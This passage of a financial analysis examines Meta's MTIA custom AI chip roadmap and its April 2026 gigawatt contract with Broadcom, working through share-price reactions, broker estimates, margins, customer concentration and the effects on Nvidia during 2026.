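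Demand on that scale, some of it from hyperscalers that were building their own chips, is strong evidence against a fall in Nvidia's sales before 2028. It is weaker evidence about later years, because Meta plans to deploy MTIA 450 and 500 only during 2027. It is also weak evidence about prices, but custom chips had not yet reduced Nvidia's margin by the quarter to July 2026, when its gross margin was still 75.0% and its revenue was 106% higher than a year earlier.

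## March 2026 commentary on Broadcom: what Meta's roadmap was worth to it

If Meta's chips took inference work from Nvidia, Broadcom stood to earn part of the money. Leo Miller argued this in detail for MarketBeat on 18 March, a week after Meta published its roadmap. He saw "clear positive implications" for Broadcom but considered the lack of a chip for training generative models an important gap.

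### The case for more chip sales

Miller's first positive was that Meta had named Broadcom as its partner. According to Miller, Broadcom had never described Meta as a custom-chip customer on an earnings call before 4 March. On 11 March, Meta's engineers wrote that they developed the chips "in close partnership with Broadcom". They gave no contract length or order size, so the statement did little more than confirm that Broadcom worked on MTIA, which most investors already assumed.

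Miller also thought that Meta's plan to release a chip every six months supported Tan's claim that most customers were moving to two chips a year. The pace matches, but in AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Tan describes "almost two parallel threads" for each customer, one for training and one for inference. Meta's chips, by contrast, mostly replace one another. Releasing chips twice as often gives Broadcom more design work, but it doesn't by itself double the computing Meta needs.

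The third positive was MTIA's move from ranking into generative inference, which Miller expected to increase chip sales. Miller pointed out that Meta's assistant had over a billion users, but that number is weaker evidence of chip demand than it seems. If each user gets ten 500-token replies a day, the assistant produces about 58 million tokens per second on average. An MTIA 450 could produce about 12,300 tokens per second in the earlier example with 100 long conversations, so Meta would need only about 14,000 chips even at three times the average load. Those chips would draw about 20 megawatts, or 2% of a gigawatt.

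Real chips would produce less than that ideal output, and the calculation leaves out images, video and the processing of prompts. The kind of reply matters more than these gaps. If every reply involved long reasoning and took 100 times as much computing, as in the estimates Deloitte cited, the same billion users would need two gigawatts. Broadcom's opportunity in generative inference therefore depends much more on what people do with Meta's assistant than on how many use it.

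### The missing training chip

Miller saw it as a negative for Broadcom that the roadmap lacked a chip for training generative models, because this suggested that significant revenue from such a chip might now be much further away.

As further evidence, Miller cited remarks by Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, at the Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March. Bloomberg's report, reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, quotes them more fully. Li said Meta had used custom chips "at the most scale" in ranking and recommendation. She said the company expected and was "hopeful" that this would expand over time, "including eventually to training AI models". She also said that Meta chose the best chip for each use based on "what we know today", and that custom silicon was "a big part of that".

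Bloomberg's headline presented Li's statement as a plan to develop training chips, while Miller took it as a sign of delay. Her words fit both readings because she stated an intention but gave no date. Meta's engineers wrote that MTIA 450 and 500 could do generative training "as needed", so Broadcom could earn something from training even without a successor to Olympus. But there was little sign that this would happen soon. In April, Meta still described MTIA as "optimized for inference and recommendation at scale".

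Whatever the gap was worth, investors could have known about it before 11 March. The accounts of Olympus's cancellation were two weeks old, and Bloomberg Law had published Li's remarks at 9:57 p.m. UTC on 4 March, three minutes before Broadcom's earnings call was due to start. Investors who bought Broadcom's shares the next morning could weigh both Li's caution and Tan's confidence.

### What investors learned on 11 March

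The table separates what Tan and Li had said on 4 March from what Meta added a week later.

| Subject | Said on 4 March | Added on 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's role | Tan confirmed it | Meta confirmed it |
| Current chips | Tan: "shipping now" | MTIA 300 is in production |
| Future volume | Tan: multiple gigawatts in 2027 and beyond | Nothing |
| Next generations | Tan: large-scale use from 2027 | Names, specifications and rough dates |
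| Generative inference | Li: wider use of custom chips over time | Main purpose of MTIA 450 and 500 |
| Training generative models | Li: "eventually" | No dedicated chip, but later MTIA chips could do some |

Meta added nothing to what Tan had said about volume, which matters most for a profit forecast, but its roadmap gave investors better evidence of how long the programme might last. In *Broadcom Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by XPU Momentum*, a note for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) asked whether Broadcom could turn its custom-chip programmes into repeatable revenue over several generations. Meta's published plans for four generations make this more likely, although they aren't orders.

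Brokers had mostly updated their views before Meta's announcement. After Broadcom's results, JPMorgan raised its price target from $475 to $500 and Rosenblatt from $450 to $500, according to Stocktwits' *Broadcom’s Q1 Earnings Beat Has Wall Street Optimistic*. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley had raised his from $462 to $470 by 9 March, according to Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Favors Broadcom as Top AI Chip Pick for 2026*. In December, Kerwin (2025) had already projected "even greater astronomic growth" for Broadcom over the next two years in the Morningstar note *Broadcom Earnings*.

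Investors were more cautious than the brokers. Cantor Fitzgerald forecast earnings of $20 a share for 2027, and Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein expected at least that much, according to the news aggregator Particle News. At the 11 March close of $341.57, Broadcom's shares cost about 17 times that figure, a modest ratio for a company whose AI revenue had just doubled. Some investors evidently doubted the forecast or Broadcom's prospects after 2027. Firm evidence of large orders could therefore still have lifted the price, but Meta's roadmap did not provide it.

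### What one gigawatt of MTIA is worth

Rasgon's figure on the March call was about $20 billion of Broadcom products per gigawatt, while Tan's minimum of $100 billion for close to 10 gigawatts implies about $10 billion per gigawatt. Morningstar's *Broadcom*, a note from summer 2026, has the same range, equating 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic with $200 billion to $400 billion of sales.

Anthropic's orders help explain why the range is so wide. By December, Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete TPU racks from Broadcom, according to AlphaStreet's transcript, and in March Tan said it would take one gigawatt in 2026. If the two figures cover the same equipment, a gigawatt of racks costs about $21 billion, close to Rasgon's number. But that price includes parts Broadcom buys from other companies. Tan said the $100 billion for 2027 was revenue "from chips, just chips" (CRN's *Broadcom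 CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*), so that revenue should be lower per gigawatt.

Meta's alternatives limit what Broadcom can charge for MTIA. If cooling, networking and other equipment use 30% of the power, one gigawatt can run 500,000 MTIA 450 chips at their rated 1,400 watts. Broadcom would earn $20,000 to $40,000 per chip, including its networking parts. On HSBC's estimates, a Rubin GPU costs about $58,000, including its share of the rack. Under the break-even formula, an MTIA chip saves Meta money only if it does more than 34% of the GPU's work at $20,000, or 69% at $40,000. Meta also has to buy the rest of the server, which raises both thresholds. The lower half of the range, $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, therefore looks more likely for MTIA.

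One gigawatt for Meta would be 10% of Broadcom's expected AI revenue of $100 billion in 2027, unless Meta paid more per gigawatt than other customers. Dividing $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt by that total gives 10% to 20%, but the upper figure is too high. If every gigawatt brought in $20 billion, 10 gigawatts would bring in $200 billion, and Meta's share would still be 10%.

To see what a gigawatt is worth to shareholders, let *R* be the revenue it brings and *m* the operating margin, the fraction left after the costs of production, research and administration. Broadcom expected a tax rate of about 16.5% and had about 4.97 billion shares, counting those it is likely to issue to staff. Then:

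earnings per share from one gigawatt = *R* × *m* × (1 − 0.165) ÷ 4.97 billion

Broadcom's chip division had an operating margin of 59% in the quarter to November 2025. Broadcom probably earns a lower margin on MTIA, partly because it passes on the cost of the memory. The margins below are assumptions.

| Operating margin | $10 billion per gigawatt | $15 billion per gigawatt | $20 billion per gigawatt |
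|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.50 | $0.76 | $1.01 |
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.01 | $1.34 |
| 50% | $0.84 | $1.26 | $1.68 |

The extremes are less likely than the middle, because revenue per gigawatt is highest when it includes many parts that Broadcom resells at little profit. If one gigawatt earned about $1 a share, it would supply 5% of the $20 a share that Cantor expected for 2027. Two gigawatts a year for five years would earn a total of about $10 a share, before discounting later earnings. The first example of a share-price surprise used the same value for the whole programme, but this is a coincidence.

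Suppose Tan's remarks had left investors 85% sure of that $10, and Meta's roadmap made them 90% sure. Broadcom's shares should then have risen by $0.50, or 0.15%, far less than the standard deviation of their daily moves, which was about $8. If some investors had still seen a 25% chance of two gigawatts of training chips, and the roadmap ended that hope, they would have subtracted about $0.50, cancelling the gain. The roadmap could therefore have contained good news for Broadcom even though its shares fell slightly on 11 March.

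This arithmetic could understate the reaction to an actual order, because investors might take one gigawatt as a sign of many more. It also covers only the chips Meta buys, not any help a successful MTIA gives Broadcom in winning other customers.

### Dependence on a few customers

Morningstar's *Broadcom Inc AVGO* calls "significant customer concentration" the main argument against the shares, with a few AI customers providing most of the chip business's revenue and growth. On its December call, Broadcom reported $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over 18 months, about $53 billion of it for custom accelerators. If both of Anthropic's orders were still outstanding, they made up 29% of the total and 40% of the accelerator orders.

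Tan's count of six customers made the business look more diversified than it was, because Google and Anthropic both use TPUs. On Rasgon's estimates for 2027, the two would take at least six of roughly 10 gigawatts. A technical problem with one generation of TPUs, or a decision by Google to use another supplier, could affect both customers' orders at once.

MTIA is worth more to Broadcom than its earnings alone suggest because it does not depend on Google's design. Two gigawatts for Meta would be about a fifth of the 2027 total. That business would still depend on Meta, and at $1 a share per gigawatt, losing it would reduce the forecast of $20 a share by about a tenth.

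Tan responded to worries about customer concentration by calling Broadcom's work with its six customers "deep, strategic, and multiyear", according to CRN. He said Broadcom provides multi-year supply agreements and had secured enough scarce components through 2028. Those agreements make it harder for a customer to leave during a shortage, since a rival might not be able to deliver. They protect Broadcom less if demand falls, because its commitments to its own suppliers could then exceed its orders.

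### Lower margins on complete racks

On the December call, Rasgon asked how far Broadcom's gross margin would fall as it sold more complete systems, and whether it could drop below 70%. Kirsten Spears, the finance chief, answered that Broadcom would be "passing through" more parts made by other companies, as it already did with the memory on XPUs. She said gross profit would rise in dollars but gross margin would fall, and she expected operating margin to come down "a bit" as well.

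A lower margin of this kind doesn't necessarily hurt shareholders. If Broadcom sells $10 billion of its own chips at a gross margin of 65%, its gross profit is $6.5 billion. If it also resells $10 billion of other companies' parts at cost, its margin halves to 32.5% but its gross profit is still $6.5 billion. But investors may mistakenly count the extra $10 billion as growth and value it as if it were as profitable as the rest.

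In March, Tan and Spears said the effect of racks would be small. The next day Cantor, one of the more optimistic brokers, still wrote of gross margins of 72% to 74%, according to Particle News, compared with 77% in the quarter Broadcom had just reported. Cantor evidently thought Broadcom could earn $20 a share even with lower margins.

Racks are probably a smaller problem with Meta than with Anthropic, because Meta designs its own and in December Tan identified only Anthropic's order as a system sale. Memory matters more for MTIA because the later chips carry more HBM. More of each chip's price will go to memory makers, so Broadcom's revenue from Meta could grow faster than its profit.

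### In-house design and rival partners

A customer that learns to manage more of the design and manufacturing itself, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling, can buy less from Broadcom. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America raised this in December, Tan called it "an overblown hypothesis" that he did not think would happen, according to VectorShift's transcript. He argued that chip technology keeps changing, and that companies developing language models must choose where to put their resources while Nvidia keeps improving its GPUs.

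In March, Tan added that "anybody can design a chip in a lab that works well," but that few companies can quickly make 100,000 of them with an affordable proportion of defects. The cancellation of Olympus supports his view that advanced chips are hard to do well. Meta's six-month schedule does too, because a company that changes partners or takes over new tasks risks missing a generation.

Meta still has more room to do this than most customers, since it acquired people with manufacturing experience when it bought Rivos. It also builds MTIA from separate chiplets, so it could, for example, take over the computing chiplets and keep buying the networking ones from Broadcom. Broadcom would remain Meta's partner, and Meta's statement of 11 March would still be true, but Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would fall. If Meta took over half of Broadcom's work on a $15 billion gigawatt, Broadcom would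 lose $7.5 billion of sales even if the number of MTIA chips stayed the same.

Customers can also hire another design company. Gaurav Gupta of Gartner told Tech Brew that Broadcom was "pretty much the partner of choice" for custom chips, and Morgan Stanley's Moore preferred it to Marvell, which also designs them. Tan said Broadcom was "by far, way out ahead" of other design partners.

The most concrete threat to Broadcom involved its work for Google rather than Meta. By the summer of 2026 there were rumours that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer best known for phone processors, was taking a share of the work on Google's TPUs. Morningstar had expected Google to bring in a second supplier, and thought Broadcom would keep most of the volume for at least five years.

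Broadcom's profit may fall even if it keeps the volume, because a second supplier gives the customer bargaining power. If Broadcom cut its $15 billion price for a gigawatt by 10% to keep an order, it would lose $1.5 billion of revenue while its costs stayed the same. With an operating margin of 40% before the cut, its profit on that gigawatt would fall by a quarter, from $6 billion to $4.5 billion.

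## April to June 2026: the Meta contract and Broadcom's June fall

Meta's March roadmap included no order volumes. On 14 April, after trading closed in New York, Meta announced a commitment to more than one gigawatt of MTIA chips developed with Broadcom.

### What Meta committed to

Broadcom will help design and package several generations of MTIA chips and supply the Ethernet technology that connects them. According to The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026), Broadcom said the new chips would be the first custom AI chips made on a 2-nanometre process, the generation after the one used for MTIA 300's computing chiplet.

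Meta committed only to the first gigawatt. It called this the first phase of a "multi-gigawatt rollout" but gave no sizes or dates for later phases, and it included the usual legal warning against relying on forward-looking statements. The partnership lasts until 2029, but that doesn't oblige Meta to keep ordering until then.

Meta did not publish a price. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) called the partnership "multibillion-dollar". That fits the earlier estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, but it also fits much smaller sums. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* put the number of processors in the hundreds of thousands.

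Tan would also leave Meta's board when his term expired and become an adviser on its custom-chip roadmap. Tom's Hardware took this as a way to avoid a conflict of interest. Tan will no longer have a board vote, but he will still have a conflict because he runs Broadcom, which profits from the roadmap. For Broadcom's shareholders, his new role probably makes it a little less likely that Meta will take the work elsewhere.

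### The reaction on 15 April

Broadcom closed at $396.72 the next day, up 4.2% from $380.78, and Nvidia closed at $198.87, up 1.2%, according to Stock Alarm. Broadcom's gain added about $76 billion to its market value.

Chip shares were rallying strongly in April 2026. On 24 April the PHLX Semiconductor Index was heading for its 18th daily gain in a row, according to Reuters' *US chipmakers hit record highs as Intel turbocharges AI rally* (2026), and it closed that day 38.6% higher than at the end of March (Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*). Broadcom had risen 21% in the six trading days before the Meta announcement.

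The index rose only 0.2% on 15 April, according to *Stock Market Update*, so the rally doesn't explain Broadcom's 4.2% gain that day. But the rally had made large moves common. Broadcom's daily changes had a standard deviation of 2.8% over the 34 trading days to 14 April, so the gain was only 1.5 standard deviations. Six of those days had larger moves.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors* (2026) reported that Broadcom's shares rose more than 3% in late trading after news of the contract came out. They opened 2.4% higher the next morning. The timing of the rise is better evidence than its size that the contract caused it, because unrelated news had little time to affect the price. The contract very likely raised the shares by roughly 2% to 3%.

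The same comparison suggests that Nvidia's gain was unrelated to Meta. Nvidia opened three cents above its previous close and made its gain during the session, when investors were buying shares in most of the largest technology companies. It was Nvidia's eleventh daily gain in a row.

So investors did not treat the contract as bad news for Nvidia, though a real loss could easily have been too small to notice in the share price. If the whole gigawatt replaced $40 billion of Nvidia equipment, the invented price used earlier, Nvidia would lose $30 billion of gross profit at a 75% gross margin. That is about 0.6% of its value of roughly $4.8 trillion, and its shares often move more than that in an hour.

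### Why a contract moved Broadcom when a roadmap had not

Unlike the roadmap, the contract set a minimum volume, just over one gigawatt. That was less than the "multiple gigawatts" Tan had forecast in March, but investors who distrusted a supplier's forecast now had Meta's agreement to part of it. The deal also covered design and packaging for several generations, which reduced the risk that Meta would soon do more of that work itself.

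Broadcom's shares had responded similarly a week earlier. On 6 April Broadcom announced a long-term agreement with Google and a larger one to supply Anthropic with computing based on Google's TPUs. Its shares rose 6.2% the next day, while Nvidia's rose 0.3%. The gap of almost six percentage points was the widest in either direction in the 34 days. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs resets Broadcom stock forecast* describes the agreements as reassurance after worries about Broadcom's revenue had pushed the shares down sharply in March. But much of the March fall had a more general cause, as Nvidia also lost 11% from 11 to 30 March, when Broadcom lost 14%.

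The first gigawatt alone cannot justify a gain of $15.94 a share, because on the earlier estimate it would earn Broadcom about $1 a share in total. But if Meta bought a gigawatt every year indefinitely, Broadcom would earn an extra $1 a share every year. Before the announcement, its shares traded at about 19 times the $20 a share that Cantor Fitzgerald expected it to earn in 2027, so investors might pay $19 for that extra dollar. At that price, the whole gain would imply that they raised their long-run forecast of Meta's purchases by about 0.8 gigawatts a year, and a gain of 2% to 3% would imply an increase of 0.4 to 0.6 gigawatts a year.

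That is a big revision for a programme Tan had already described as multi-gigawatt, but it is possible if many investors had not believed him. The rally may also have helped, since investors already buying chip shares tend to give good news more weight.

The contrast with 11 March is also uncertain. Broadcom beat the market by 3.4 percentage points on 15 April and trailed it by 0.2 points on 11 March. Chance could produce that 3.6-point gap, since the difference between two ordinary days has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The late-trading jump is the main reason to think the contrast is real.

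### The June results and the fall on 4 June

Broadcom's shares kept rising after the Meta deal. By the close on 3 June, they had gained 55% since the end of March, according to Barchart. Broadcom published its second-quarter results that evening. The next day its shares fell 12.6%, from $479.23 to $418.91, cutting the company's market value by about $285 billion. Trading volume was more than three times the average, according to the market-data site Stoculator.

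Broadcom (2026) reported strong results on its earnings call. Revenue was $22.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier. Semiconductor revenue was $15 billion, of which AI chips and networking brought in $10.8 billion, up 143%. The company also took more than $30 billion in new AI orders in the quarter.

Analysts and reporters gave several reasons for the fall:

- Tan repeated his forecast of more than $100 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2027, and investors had hoped he would raise it.
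- Broadcom forecast $16 billion of AI revenue for the next quarter. Analysts expected $16.36 billion, according to Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble* (2026).
- Total revenue was $80 million below estimates, the first miss since December 2024. Software was responsible, as SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026) shows, because semiconductor revenue beat its own target.
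- The shares had risen 15% in the two weeks before the results. Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown called the fall a case of "very high expectations meeting a market that wanted perfection" (BNN Bloomberg's *Broadcom set to shed US$300 billion in value* (2026)).
- Competition was growing. Marvell had just forecast more than $10 billion of custom-chip revenue in 2029.

The unchanged 2027 forecast was probably the most important cause of the fall. SiliconANGLE reports that the shares fell a little when the results came out and much further after Tan declined to raise the forecast. The two misses were also tiny compared with the $285 billion loss in market value.

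Suppose investors had already assumed $120 billion for 2027. At an operating margin of 50%, a tax rate of 16% and 4.94 billion shares, the missing $20 billion would have added $1.70 to earnings per share. Broadcom's shares traded at about 30 times expected earnings, so losing that $1.70 would lower the price by about $51, which is most of the actual fall.

Investors had some reason to expect more. Tan forecast AI revenue of $56 billion for fiscal 2026, which left about $20.8 billion for the fourth quarter after subtracting the first two quarters' revenue and the third-quarter forecast. Broadcom would then need to average only $25 billion a quarter in fiscal 2027 to reach $100 billion, a slow increase for a business that expected to grow 48% in the next quarter alone. Tan said the $100 billion forecast was on track "if not stronger" and that he did not intend to update it every quarter. Ben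 Bajarin of the consultancy Creative Strategies agreed that nothing had slowed down and said Broadcom "just didn't raise" the forecast.

Confusion over Broadcom's figures may have worsened the fall. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan told Tan on the call that the $56 billion implied a drop in AI revenue in the fourth quarter, when it implied a rise of about 30%. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked why 10 gigawatts would bring in only $100 billion if each gigawatt was worth $15 billion to $20 billion. Tan replied that revenue per gigawatt would increase with each generation of chips, which did not explain the discrepancy.

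Two other statements could have worried investors more than anything about Meta. Tan said he expected Google, a much larger customer, to have "some diversity of sources" for its chips. Broadcom also forecast that its gross margin would fall from 77.1% to about 74%. The finance chief, Kirsten Spears, attributed this to AI chips' growing share of sales. Tan said Broadcom would sell only chips, which ended the argument about low-margin racks.

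Most analysts did not become more pessimistic. At least 22 raised their price targets, according to BNN Bloomberg, and Parameter reports that Erste Group upgraded the shares to a buy on 5 June. The analysts evidently thought the business was still doing well but the share price had risen too far.

Broadcom fell another 7.9% on 5 June, bringing its two-day loss to almost 20%, according to Reuters (2026). The main cause this time was strong American jobs figures, which raised fears of higher interest rates. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost 10.3%, its worst day since March 2020, and Nvidia fell 6.2% to $205.10, according to Baselight (2026). Fortune (2026) traces the start of the sell-off to Broadcom's forecast, but Broadcom fell less than the index that Friday. It ended the week at about $386, below its close on the day after the Meta deal.

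### Whether Meta's chips had slipped

On the June call, Tan gave the first timetable for Meta's order. The table compares it with what he said in March and what the companies announced in April.

| | March | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm volume | None given | More than 1 GW committed | 1 GW order received |
| Planned volume | "Multiple gigawatts" | "Multi-gigawatt rollout" | 3 GW |
| Timing | "2027 and beyond" | Partnership to 2029, no delivery dates | First GW delivered from the second half of 2027; all 3 GW by the end of 2028 |

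The June statement is consistent with the March one if Tan meant a total over several years, but it does not fit Stacy Rasgon's count of at least two gigawatts for Meta in 2027 alone. If the first gigawatt only starts to arrive in the second half of that year, Meta will probably receive one gigawatt or less in 2027. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom's 2027 revenue from Meta would be at least $10 billion to $15 billion lower than Rasgon's count implied.

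"Clarification" describes the news better than "delay", because Tan had never confirmed Rasgon's figure or given a delivery date. For investors who had used that figure, though, the effect was the same as a delay. The news was also somewhat disappointing because it ruled out the most favorable interpretation of Tan's March remark.

Meta's roadmap gives more reason to suspect a delay, since it scheduled MTIA 450 for early 2027 and deliveries that start in the second half of that year would be too late. However, Broadcom was already shipping MTIA chips in March, before it had the one-gigawatt order, so it could supply the first MTIA 450s under a separate order. On its next earnings call, Broadcom said the Meta programme "remains on track" and that it would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027, according to a transcript on Stock Alarm. That makes a serious delay less likely,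 although Broadcom, as the supplier, has an incentive to sound confident.

Tan may also have meant the second half of Broadcom's fiscal year, which starts around the beginning of May. He used "second half" that way for 2026 on the same call. Deliveries could then begin two months earlier than if he meant the calendar year.

The plan still puts most of the deliveries in 2028. If Broadcom delivers half a gigawatt to Meta in 2027, it must deliver 2.5 gigawatts in 2028 to reach three. Tan reported an order for only the first gigawatt; the other two were still only expected. He used firmer wording for OpenAI, citing a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027.

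Rasgon asked on the call whether the 2027 total had changed. Tan said that about 10 gigawatts was "still very much intact" and that "nothing has changed", though he agreed that most shipments would come in the second half. But Reuters reported a slight increase, to more than 10 gigawatts. If Tan's March total had included two gigawatts for Meta, other customers must since have made up the difference.

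Meta's timetable probably played almost no part in the fall on 4 June. The analysts quoted by Reuters and BNN Bloomberg did not mention it. The timing of the fall does not rule it out, because Tan read out the timetable shortly after he repeated the $100 billion forecast, but the sums are small. If an investor had expected two gigawatts for Meta in 2027 and now expected half a gigawatt that year and the other 1.5 a year later, the delay would cost about 14 cents a share, assuming earnings of $1 a share per gigawatt and a discount rate of 10%. Losing all three gigawatts would cost about $3 a share, a twentieth of the $60.32 that Broadcom's shares lost that day.

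## July to December 2026: production plans, supplier investments and share prices

On 9 July Reuters reported that Meta would put an MTIA chip into production in September and roughly double its computing capacity. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* that Meta had announced neither plan and declined to comment on the specifics. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia Stock Is Struggling in 2026* (2026) adds that Meta was aiming for 14 gigawatts in 2027 and had tested the chip in six weeks without finding major problems.

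The chip was most likely MTIA 450. MTIA 300 was already in production in March, and Meta had finished lab tests of MTIA 400 by then, so the tests that Reuters reported in July probably involved a later chip. According to *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026), Bank of America expected Meta to deploy MTIA 450, code-named Arke, in the first half of 2027. That fits a September production start, since manufacturing, packaging and installation take several months. MTIA 400 is still possible, because Meta gave no deployment date for it in March.

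It is unclear whether production began on time, but Broadcom said in early September that the Meta programme was on track, which makes a serious problem before then less likely.

The report did no obvious damage to Nvidia's share price. Soon afterwards, The Motley Fool described $345 as 70% above the current price, which implies a price of about $203, compared with a close of $205.10 on 5 June. This comparison is too rough to isolate a single day's move.

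The capacity target should have reassured Nvidia's shareholders. Doubling to 14 gigawatts means adding about seven. On the timetable Hock Tan gave in June, Broadcom would start delivering Meta's first full gigawatt of MTIA chips in the second half of 2027, so those chips could account for at most about a seventh of the increase. Most of the rest would have to run on chips from Nvidia, AMD or Google.

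### Why Nvidia lagged other chip companies

The Motley Fool noted in July that Nvidia's shares had gained 7% since the start of the year, compared with 58% for the PHLX Semiconductor Index. It attributed the gap more to investors' perceptions than to Nvidia's results, and found those perceptions understandable given the news about Meta's chip.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The research firm TrendForce expected sales of custom AI processors to grow 45% in 2026, compared with 16% for GPUs. TrendForce was probably counting chips rather than dollars, since Nvidia's revenue was growing several times faster than 16%. But investors worried about Nvidia's market share would look for the number of custom chips to grow faster than the number of GPUs.

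Broadcom's share price is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors were leaving Nvidia because they expected custom chips to win. If they had been, Broadcom, the largest designer of custom chips, should have done at least as well as the index. Its shares cost $380.00 on 18 August, only 11% more than on 11 March, and by 23 October they were down 7.1% for the year, according to Griffin (2026), in *Why Is Broadcom Inc. (NASDAQ: AVGO) Stock Down 7% This Year?*. Other companies produced most of the index's gain, including Intel, which had helped drive the April rally.

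The gap is also too large for lost sales to explain. Nvidia was worth roughly $4.5 trillion at the start of the year, so trailing the index by 51 percentage points left it worth about $2.3 trillion less than if it had matched the index. In July its shares traded at 23 times expected earnings. At that ratio, $2.3 trillion corresponds to $100 billion of annual profit, and at a gross margin of 75% Nvidia would have to lose at least $133 billion of annual sales to lose that much. That is twice the revenue Broadcom's entire AI chip business was bringing in by the summer.

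Nvidia also seemed to be gaining market share in inference. The Motley Fool, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia's share of AI inference chips rose by eight percentage points in a year, to 74% in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's inference revenue exceeded the combined AI revenue of rivals such as Broadcom and AMD. These figures cover a period when Meta was using MTIA mainly for ranking and recommendation, so they can't show how Nvidia will do against MTIA 450. But they contradict the worry that a shift towards inference would by itself cost Nvidia its lead.

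Custom chips may still have contributed to the gap by making investors less sure of Nvidia's profits after 2027. Nvidia's ratio of 23 was low for a company whose revenue was doubling, and barely above the S&P 500's average of 21.5. Doubts about how long AI spending could last would also lower the ratio, and the share price alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

### The summer's results

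Broadcom (2026) published its third-quarter results on 2 September. Revenue rose 86% to $29.6 billion, including $16.7 billion from AI chips, up 221%. That was slightly more than either Tan or the analysts had forecast in June.

Nvidia's revenue rose 106% in its quarter to 26 July, which covers almost the same months and so allows a rough comparison. The year-earlier figures below are calculated from the growth rates.

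| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $46.7 billion | $96.2 billion | $49.5 billion |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $5.2 billion | $16.7 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Nvidia's share of the two combined | 90% | 85% | |

Broadcom grew faster, but Nvidia added more than four times as many dollars. The comparison leaves out AMD and the custom chips that other companies design, and it includes Nvidia's sales outside data centres, so the five-point drop is only a rough guide to Nvidia's market share.

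Little of Broadcom's growth could have come from Meta's one-gigawatt order, because deliveries were at least eight months away. Broadcom was shipping earlier MTIA chips but did not disclose how much of its revenue came from Meta.

Broadcom's share price made no lasting gain after the results. The shares traded at $362.48 on 19 August, two weeks before the results (Griffin, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 4.6%*), and at $361.99 on 11 September (Ryder, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 4.8%*).

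### Bank of America's estimate of Meta's savings

In September Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using MTIA instead of buying other companies' chips. Duprey lists three assumptions behind the figure:

- Meta deploys five to six gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027, at a total cost of roughly $200 billion.
- Chips make up 60% of that cost.
- MTIA costs about 40% less than equivalent chips from outside suppliers.

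Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the headline number, but they give $48 billion. That would be the saving if every chip were an MTIA. The calculation needs a fourth factor, *s*, the fraction of the work that MTIA takes over:

saving = $200 billion × 0.6 × 0.4 × *s* = $48 billion × *s*

A saving of $8.5 billion requires *s* to be about 18%. Eighteen percent of five to six gigawatts is 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts, about the size of the order that Meta announced in April. Assuming that Meta installs the whole first gigawatt in 2027 would therefore give Bank of America's figure, though the bank may have reached it some other way.

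That assumption looks optimistic. If Broadcom starts deliveries in the second half of 2027 and Meta has half a gigawatt running by December, the saving falls to a little over $4 billion. It also falls by half if MTIA is 20% cheaper rather than 40%. The bank's 40% was already more cautious than the claim by Tan, who had told investors that custom chips could outperform GPUs at half the cost, according to Duprey. Meta has published nothing that would show how much cheaper MTIA is.

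Under the same assumptions, Meta would spend about $21 billion on outside chips for this work if it didn't have MTIA. If all of that would have gone to Nvidia, Nvidia's lost sales would equal about three weeks of its data-centre sales at the summer's pace. MTIA chips at a 40% discount would cost Meta about $13 billion, and Broadcom would bill most of that. This falls within the $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt that seemed most likely in March.

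On Meta's second-quarter call, finance chief Susan Li said custom silicon would provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", a benefit that the bank's calculation leaves out. If Meta used that leverage to get a 5% discount on $100 billion of GPU purchases, it would save $5 billion, more than half as much as it would save from the chips themselves. Nvidia's steady gross margin suggests that its customers had so far won few, if any, such discounts.

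Li also said Meta's plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity", so Meta is unlikely to cut its GPU orders before 2028.

### MediaTek, Qualcomm and Arm

Broadcom may have to share Meta's custom-chip spending. In *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, Liu (2026) cites chip industry sources who expected Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, and Broadcom to remain Meta's key partners. They also described MediaTek as a clear partner and said Arm, which licenses processor designs, was involved.

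These roles would not necessarily take work from Broadcom. An AI data centre contains central processors and networking chips as well as accelerators, and Broadcom's agreement to co-develop MTIA runs until 2029. The report suggests a risk to Broadcom mainly in later generations of MTIA, because Meta already works with companies that could bid for parts of the chips. One of them, MediaTek, was rumoured to be doing the same with Google's TPUs.

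Liu's sources also thought Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's. That growth could increase Broadcom's revenue from Meta even if Broadcom received a smaller share of Meta's spending on custom chips. For example, if that spending doubled and Broadcom's share fell from 100% to two thirds, its revenue from Meta would still rise by a third.

### Three chip suppliers buy shares in Meta

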